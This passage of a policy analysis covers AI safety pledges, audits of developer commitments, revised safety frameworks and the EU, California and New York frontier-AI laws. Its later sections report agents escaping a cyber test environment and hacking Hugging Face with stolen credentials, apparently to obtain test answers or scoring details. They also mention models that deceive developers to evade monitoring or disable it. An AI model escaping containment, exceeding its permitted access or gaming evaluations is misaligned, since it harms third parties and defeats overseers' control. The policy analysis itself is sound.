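Finally, the regulator in these models has authority over every developer. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that companies might relocate to avoid burdensome rules, and that countries might compete to attract them, but leave both for future work. The race model gives a rough idea of the effect. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a developer whose rival is safe gains about 10 per round by skipping safety precautions, so a penalty slightly above 10 keeps it safe. If the rival is unsafe and abroad, beyond the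 regulator's authority, the developer gains about 30 per round by skipping them, so the penalty has to be about three times as large. Even with that penalty, the developer that complies loses the race to its rival, which still has a 60% chance of disaster.

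## Audits of what developers promised

In the race model, developers kept their agreements only when someone could punish violations. The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had no penalty for breaking them, so they show how far reputation alone can make a company comply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked each promise against what the companies had published about themselves.

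### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. Red-team their models, using people inside and outside the company.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
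3. Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.
7. Do research on risks to society.
8. Put AI to work on society's greatest challenges.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, so it did not apply to any model from a company that stayed behind the frontier. The September text fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

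Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the pledge itself. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

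The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI led Anthropic by only one indicator. The scorers initially disagreed about a quarter of the time, which could explain that lead but not the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

The results for single indicators are more informative than the totals:

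| Promise | Companies with adequate public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information on risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the pledge | 2 |
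| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that took little effort or helped sell the product, such as reporting what a model can do, which is close to advertising. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, but the researchers could not establish that members shared information about risks there.

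Weight security matters more for preventing catastrophic harm, because a thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies scored an average of 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Some of the zeros are less alarming because several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to steal.

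By contrast, the average score for watermarking, 92%, was inflated because half the companies got the points without making any audio or image models to mark. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators. A company that got all four points this way and scored 11 out of 30 overall would score 7 out of 26 if those indicators were excluded, or 27% instead of 37%.

### What a score based on disclosure measures

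A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well without saying how, and it would have good security reasons to keep some of the details secret.

A company that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws has good reason to advertise the reward, since people can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. The average score on the commitment to offer such rewards was 34%, and the eight companies that scored zero probably failed to meet it rather than meeting it in secret.

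The scores can also be too generous, because a company gets the point for taking any step, however weak. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published on the first anniversary of the pledge, gives more examples. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward schemes for security flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Transformer that the pledge's wording was so vague that such a scheme arguably complied. OpenAI earned every red-teaming point in the audit, although it reportedly rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in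 a week.

The audit also can't show how much of the 52% is due to signing, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023 or scored similar companies that never signed. OpenAI, for example, had already brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the pledge.

The gap between early and late signatories raises the same difficulty. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group about 45%. Both had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who were all the July signatories except Inflection, averaged 74%. Inflection scored 37%, no better than a typical late signatory. This is only weak evidence that belonging to the Forum matters more than signing early, because Inflection is one company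 and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in early 2024.

The audit shows that outsiders have difficulty noticing a breach. Four researchers read hundreds of documents and often still could not tell whether a company had kept its pledge. This weakens the only penalty for breaking a pledge, which is loss of reputation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as compliance, and that companies report after six months on what they did, including what they changed because of the pledge.

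### Repeated scorings

Two indices have graded AI companies more than once, which at least shows the direction of change. The first, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is published by a team led from Stanford University. It uses 100 indicators of how much a developer discloses about a model's data, computing power, capabilities, risks and use. Wang and colleagues took their method from this index.

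The average on that index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. It rose partly because in 2024 the researchers began asking developers to submit their own reports, in which the developers revealed new information on about 17 indicators each. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable either, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Still, a drop of that size suggests that transparency does not keep spreading by itself once companies adopt it.

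IBM scored 95 in the December 2025 round, the large frontier developers scored in the middle, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. In the White House audit, the frontier developers had ranked at the top and IBM in the middle, with 53%. A company's rank therefore depends heavily on what the scorers ask, and a company can be open about its training data without doing much about catastrophic risk.

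The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades each company on its safety practices, on the American scale from A to F. The first three editions gave these overall grades to the companies that appeared in all of them:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
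| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu | D | F | D |

Five of the six grades rose over the year and one ended where it began. The panel and the questions changed between editions, so a one-step change in a grade could be noise, but the general improvement probably isn't. Companies improved least in the area with the highest stakes, their plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. No company got better than a D for these plans in either 2025 edition.

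The two indices show different trends because they measure different things. A developer can improve its safety testing while publishing less about how it built the model, and it has commercial reasons to do both, because a good safety record attracts customers and training methods are trade secrets.

### How developers rewrote their safety frameworks

A score for having a safety framework does not measure how demanding the framework is. Several developers made important changes to their frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

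Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before those safeguards were ready. In May 2025 the company narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Shortly afterwards it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Yet Anthropic was the only company in the White House audit with public evidence of a programme against insider threats.

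A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The third version of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts some of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic said it would consider holding back if it was ahead of its rivals and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It also added promises to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to have outside reviewers examine some of those reports.

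The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities OpenAI tracks and added several research areas, such as models that hide their abilities during tests.

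Google DeepMind had a similar condition. In its framework of February 2025, the company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In September 2025 it extended the framework to harmful manipulation and to models that might resist being shut down, and began to require safety reviews for some large-scale internal uses. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depends on rivals in a less obvious way. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model can become acceptable to release once a competitor has released something just as dangerous.

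Developers extended these documents to cover more dangers and promised more reporting, but weakened the promises that could force them to stop.

The companies have a serious argument for conditional promises. If the most careful developer pauses while others carry on, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and a less careful developer in the lead. Conditional safety also did well in part of the race model, but only because the agreement bound both sides and penalized whoever broke it. A clause in a company's own framework binds nobody else, and the company decides when a rival has triggered it. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them unless a rule binds that developer too.

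### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The administration chose a new pledge instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

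1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
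4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, which would pursue people who misuse the models, as the agencies that would deal with trouble. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

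The accord may have added little to what its signatories were already doing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they already followed several of the practices, including internal controls. But an OpenAI model had still bypassed the control meant to keep it off the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta had also reported models reaching systems outside their tests. The first layer therefore consists mainly of controls that the companies already had and that had failed, so the second and third layers, where someone checks the controls, are more valuable.

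Those layers are an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. In other respects the accord repeats the faults that Wang and colleagues found. It doesn't define a "robust" control or set a level of danger at which a company must stop. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as companies whose main business is training frontier models. The auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

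The administration has at least followed up on the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force met the six companies and set a deadline for the third layer. The companies are to have external auditors by 31 December 2026, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Public deadlines make a breach easier to notice, because anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but they don't show whether the auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the accord a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair because the companies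 choose and pay their auditors.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Two of the signatories have gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, states that the company can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

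OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

This access addresses the main weakness of audits based on disclosure. An assessor inside the company can check whether it protects its weights, without the company having to publish the details, and whether a safety test was thorough or rushed. The effect on a pledge then depends on how much of what assessors find reaches the public. The firm in the earlier example would spend $10 million to comply and lose $25 million if the public learned of a breach, so with no legal penalty it keeps its promise only if the chance of exposure is above 0.4. Suppose that assessors would detect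 a breach 80% of the time. The chance of exposure is then 0.8 if they can publish everything, but falls below 0.4 if the company can withhold more than half of such findings. How much the company can redact could therefore determine whether the arrangement changes its behaviour.

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could later withdraw the invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiner away. The examiner's agency can also order the bank to fix the problems the examiner finds, a power these assessors lack. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to correct the failures the testers find.

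### Pledges as a first draft of law

Defenders of pledges can accept most of this and still argue that pledges are useful. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that pledges are quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see a prototype of a policy in action. On this view, a pledge succeeds if it spreads a practice that later becomes normal or compulsory, even if many signatories comply poorly.

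The history of safety frameworks is the best evidence for this. Before the Seoul summit in late May 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one, and Google DeepMind had done so only a few days earlier. At the summit, 16 companies promised to publish their own. By late 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Unlike most of the 2023 pledge, the Seoul pledge had a deadline and covered something anyone could check. California legislators then had working examples to copy when they made publication compulsory. The prospect of that law and of European rules probably also encouraged some companies to write a framework.

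Government testing has spread in a similar way. In the White House audit, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government examine their models. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and that officials had renegotiated arrangements from the Biden years. Voluntary testing thus continued under a new administration that was much more hostile to regulation.

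Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to report their safety tests. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the order as having "built on" the voluntary commitments. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation is a reason to keep pledges as a fallback, but it also shows that a pledge turned into an executive order is less durable than a statute.

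Embedded assessors may become the next example. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to host outside evaluators. Congress should be able to learn from OpenAI's own trial what access assessors need and which redactions are reasonable, details that are hard to write into law without experience.

These cases support the claim that pledges spread practices that are easy to adopt and check, such as publishing a document or signing a testing agreement, which is less than their defenders usually claim. There is much weaker evidence that pledges hold a company to a promise that has become hard to keep. The frameworks suggest the opposite, because as competition grew, developers loosened their promises to stop, which may be the ones needed to prevent a catastrophe.

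A pledge can also take the place of a law. Duball calls the Joint Commitment a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. The companies meant the 2023 pledge to last only until regulation replaced it, but the 2026 signatories treated a law as only a possibility.

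## What developers did once rules could be enforced

Two laws with penalties now apply to frontier developers: the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will also apply in 2027. All three leave developers to write much of their own safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such laws, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

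### What the three laws require

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

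The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and report on each model before its release. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. A signatory can show that it complies by following the code, while a company that refuses has to convince the AI Office in some other way.

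SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, send summaries of the risks from models in internal use to the state, report "critical safety incidents", and protect whistleblowers. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

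New York copied much of this. Its law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, while California usually allows 15 days. The law also creates an office to administer it within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Both that office and the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Davis Polk.

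| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, report on new models and critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
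| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |

The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert about the final version of the law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 2027 instead.

The laws differ most in who looks for breaches. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. California has no such inspector, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. New York's office could become more like an inspector, depending on its budget and the rules it writes.

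### The penalties against the cost of delay

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly the rate The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI in November 2026, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The largest Californian penalty for one violation would be about ten minutes of revenue.

Delay is usually the most expensive thing a safety rule can require. A developer that delays a new model goes on selling its old ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new one would have earned. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, a month's delay costs about $208 million. Leaving reputation aside, the largest EU fine makes the delay worthwhile if the developer's chance of having to pay it is above 14%. The fine for a single violation of SB 53 is too small to make the delay worthwhile, even if detection is certain. California's attorney general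 would have to prove more than 200 violations, and New York would have to prove about 70 under its own law.

Regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offence, and companies appeal. If the Commission's typical fine were $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, a developer would still do better by releasing the model on time, even if it were certain to pay the fine.

California and New York both reduced their penalties late in the legislative process. The maximum in California's SB 53 had been $10 million, according to an analysis by State Assembly staff. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original penalties would have been too small to justify a month's delay, but they could have justified cheaper precautions. With a 20%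 chance of detection, a $10 million penalty would justify spending $2 million on compliance, enough for some serious outside testing, while a $1 million penalty justifies only $200,000.

Besides fining a developer, the Commission can restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from Europe, two months off the market would cost about $1.7 billion, more than the largest fine. The threat of such an order may therefore do more than the fine to make a developer comply, as long as the developer believes the Commission would issue one against a product that European businesses depend on.

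### Conduct before and after the laws

The pledges and the code with legal consequences differed most clearly in who signed them. Meta signed the White House pledge in 2023, the Seoul pledge in 2024 and the Joint Commitment in 2026, none of which had a penalty. It refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta may have had good objections, since the code also covers copyright, over which Meta had expensive lawsuits. Still, its record fits the suspicion that some companies sign pledges partly because nobody can enforce them.

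Most large developers already had a safety framework when SB 53 made one compulsory, so the law did little to bring those frameworks about. It may have made developers follow them, and OpenAI is the best test case for that so far.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. The company said it would assign every new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on OpenAI's next three releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

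OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and it describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. No court has ruled on the dispute.

Writing down a tier costs almost nothing, so by the arithmetic above, even a $1 million penalty should have been enough to make OpenAI do it. Perhaps the company sincerely thought the older assessment was sufficient, or the real cost may have been the safeguards that a high tier would have committed it to. The case does support one prediction of the compliance condition, that a duty to publish makes breaches easier to spot. A small nonprofit could compare the framework with the release reports and see what was missing. For most of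 the White House promises, four researchers had often been unable to tell whether companies had kept them.

Incident reports are harder to judge because California receives them in confidence. Its first annual summary, which will not name companies, is not due until 2027 (ZwillGen, 2025). Until then, the public has to rely on what companies choose to disclose, and California's suit against OpenAI suggests that this can omit most incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. If the claim is right, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

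There is less sign that the laws have slowed releases. Anthropic held back its Mythos model on its own judgement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating its cyber risk "critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, while SB 53 was in force and the Commission could already impose fines. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Meta did keep some models that handle images out of the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not begun, and the dispute was largely about data protection.

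#### Why there is no clean comparison

Researchers would ideally measure a law's effect by comparing developers under it with similar developers outside it, but there are hardly any outside it. The same few companies are subject to all of these laws, and they sell much the same models everywhere. Researchers could in principle compare developers just below California's $500 million threshold with those just above it, but there are too few of either to learn much from the comparison.

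Comparing the same companies before and after a law's start date has other problems. Companies prepare in advance, so some of the law's effect appears before that date. Other events in the same months may also have changed what companies did: the models became much more capable, the White House was pressing for a separate accord, and several developers had embarrassing accidents.

The number of disclosed incidents can rise even when a law makes developers safer. Suppose developers have 100 incidents a year and disclose 10% of them. If a new law reduces incidents to 80 and raises the share disclosed to 50%, disclosed incidents would rise from 10 to 40 a year.

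### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models were working as agents, using software tools to do tasks with little human direction. They got out, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, and they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR, which investigated independently, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored.

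What OpenAI knew before the attack matters more for judging the rules than the harm, which was small. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a similar claim from a public-interest law nonprofit, which alleged in a private suit in September that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Both claims come from parties who want to win a case. If the claims are true, OpenAI noticed the warnings but failed to act on them.

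#### What the rules required at the time

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months and it covered OpenAI. The state nevertheless said that the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury.
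2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI could dispute whether the agents deceived it and whether catastrophic risk had materially risen.

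The narrow wording was partly deliberate. The Assembly's analysis lists a late change to the bill that limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would probably have covered the break-in, because it counted events that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. New York's final law takes some of its key definitions from California, so it may have the same gap.

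The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. The developers' duties had already applied for a year, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether they cover tests of this kind. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, a requirement that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it never intended to test anything in the real world, though the Commission could respond that the agents ended up there anyway.

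No new AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about the break-in. The company disclosed it voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation, since Hugging Face or its customers could have revealed the attack first.

#### What followed

A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines such an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face case but not, for example, a model that disabled its developer's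 own monitoring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports from about the same time that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. CBS News reported in mid-October that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is using its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices.

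Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. Both are general laws much older than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

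The suit also asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count deceptive statements separately, which is how Johnson & Johnson came to owe California $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, with no fixed cap. The older law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53.

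Voluntary promises may also be legally enforceable, because a company that advertises a safety practice it doesn't follow may be deceiving its customers, and a state can sue over that. If Bonta wins, breaking a public promise will become riskier for every developer. Some may respond by keeping their promises and others by making vaguer ones.

The European Commission has moved more slowly. In early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations into agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms could open that month.

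#### Did binding rules fail?

California's SB 53 was in force when the agents got out, but it did not specify how developers had to contain a model under test. It required them to write a framework and follow it. OpenAI was free to say little about containment, and the state then had no reporting rule that applied to the incident. The break-in was mainly a failure of coverage, because the law applied to OpenAI but did not regulate this conduct, so it does not show that binding rules are ineffective. A larger fine would have made no difference, since the incident broke no specific rule.

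Another possible explanation is that the rules were too new. This fits the AI Act, because the Commission could not fine anyone in July, and the RAISE Act, which had not taken effect. It fits SB 53 less well, because another year in force would not have changed the law's definition of an incident.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, offers a more lenient standard for judging the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, by trusting companies to manage those risks and giving the government the means to check their claims. The Hugging Face case produced evidence, including an exact description of what the law had missed, but little of it came through SB 53. Most came from OpenAI's own disclosure, METR's investigation and a subpoena. The Carnegie report concludes that California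 needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

OpenAI has tightened its test environments, restricted their access to the internet and added monitoring. These steps are not clear evidence that enforcement is working, because OpenAI had announced them by 26 August, before Bonta opened his investigation. The suit therefore can't have caused them, although the company may have expected something of the kind. No court has yet ordered anything, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information".

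The case is good evidence that governments can use general legal powers to obtain information and penalize companies after an accident, but it is almost no evidence that the new AI laws prevent accidents. Enforcement afterwards may be enough for a harm this small, because the company survives, pays and learns. It would be of little use after a catastrophe, so rules against catastrophic harm have to apply to near misses and to models still being tested.

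### Duties on deployers

SB 53 regulates developers, and the RAISE Act doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, JD Supra notes. A hospital or bank that builds on a frontier model has no duties under either law. It has to follow the developer's contractual terms of use and the rules that already apply to its sector.

The AI Act requires a developer to tell the firms that build on its model what the model can and can't do, so that they can meet their own obligations. A firm that changes a model enough becomes a provider itself and takes on the developer's duties for the part it changed. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25. A hospital that adapts the model to its own records might use 10^21, or 0.001% of the original, which is far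 below the threshold.

This spares ordinary businesses obligations they could not meet. But retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little computing power, so someone can do it without becoming a provider under this test. The Act then relies on the original developer to foresee the change.

Deployers have heavier duties if they use AI for a purpose the Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, lending, medical devices or running an electricity grid. The company that sells such a system must manage its risks, test it and keep technical records. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, also takes on the seller's duties.

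Almost none of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. A few bans already apply to deployers, including one on "nudification" apps.

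For now, Europe has binding duties on developers and few on deployers. In the supply-chain model of Laufer and colleagues, this is safer than the reverse, because the rule that backfired was a weak minimum standard for the deployer alone. The postponement still has a drawback where only the deployer can do the work. For example, a developer can't decide who will watch over the AI that helps run a power station, or check whether that person is paying attention.

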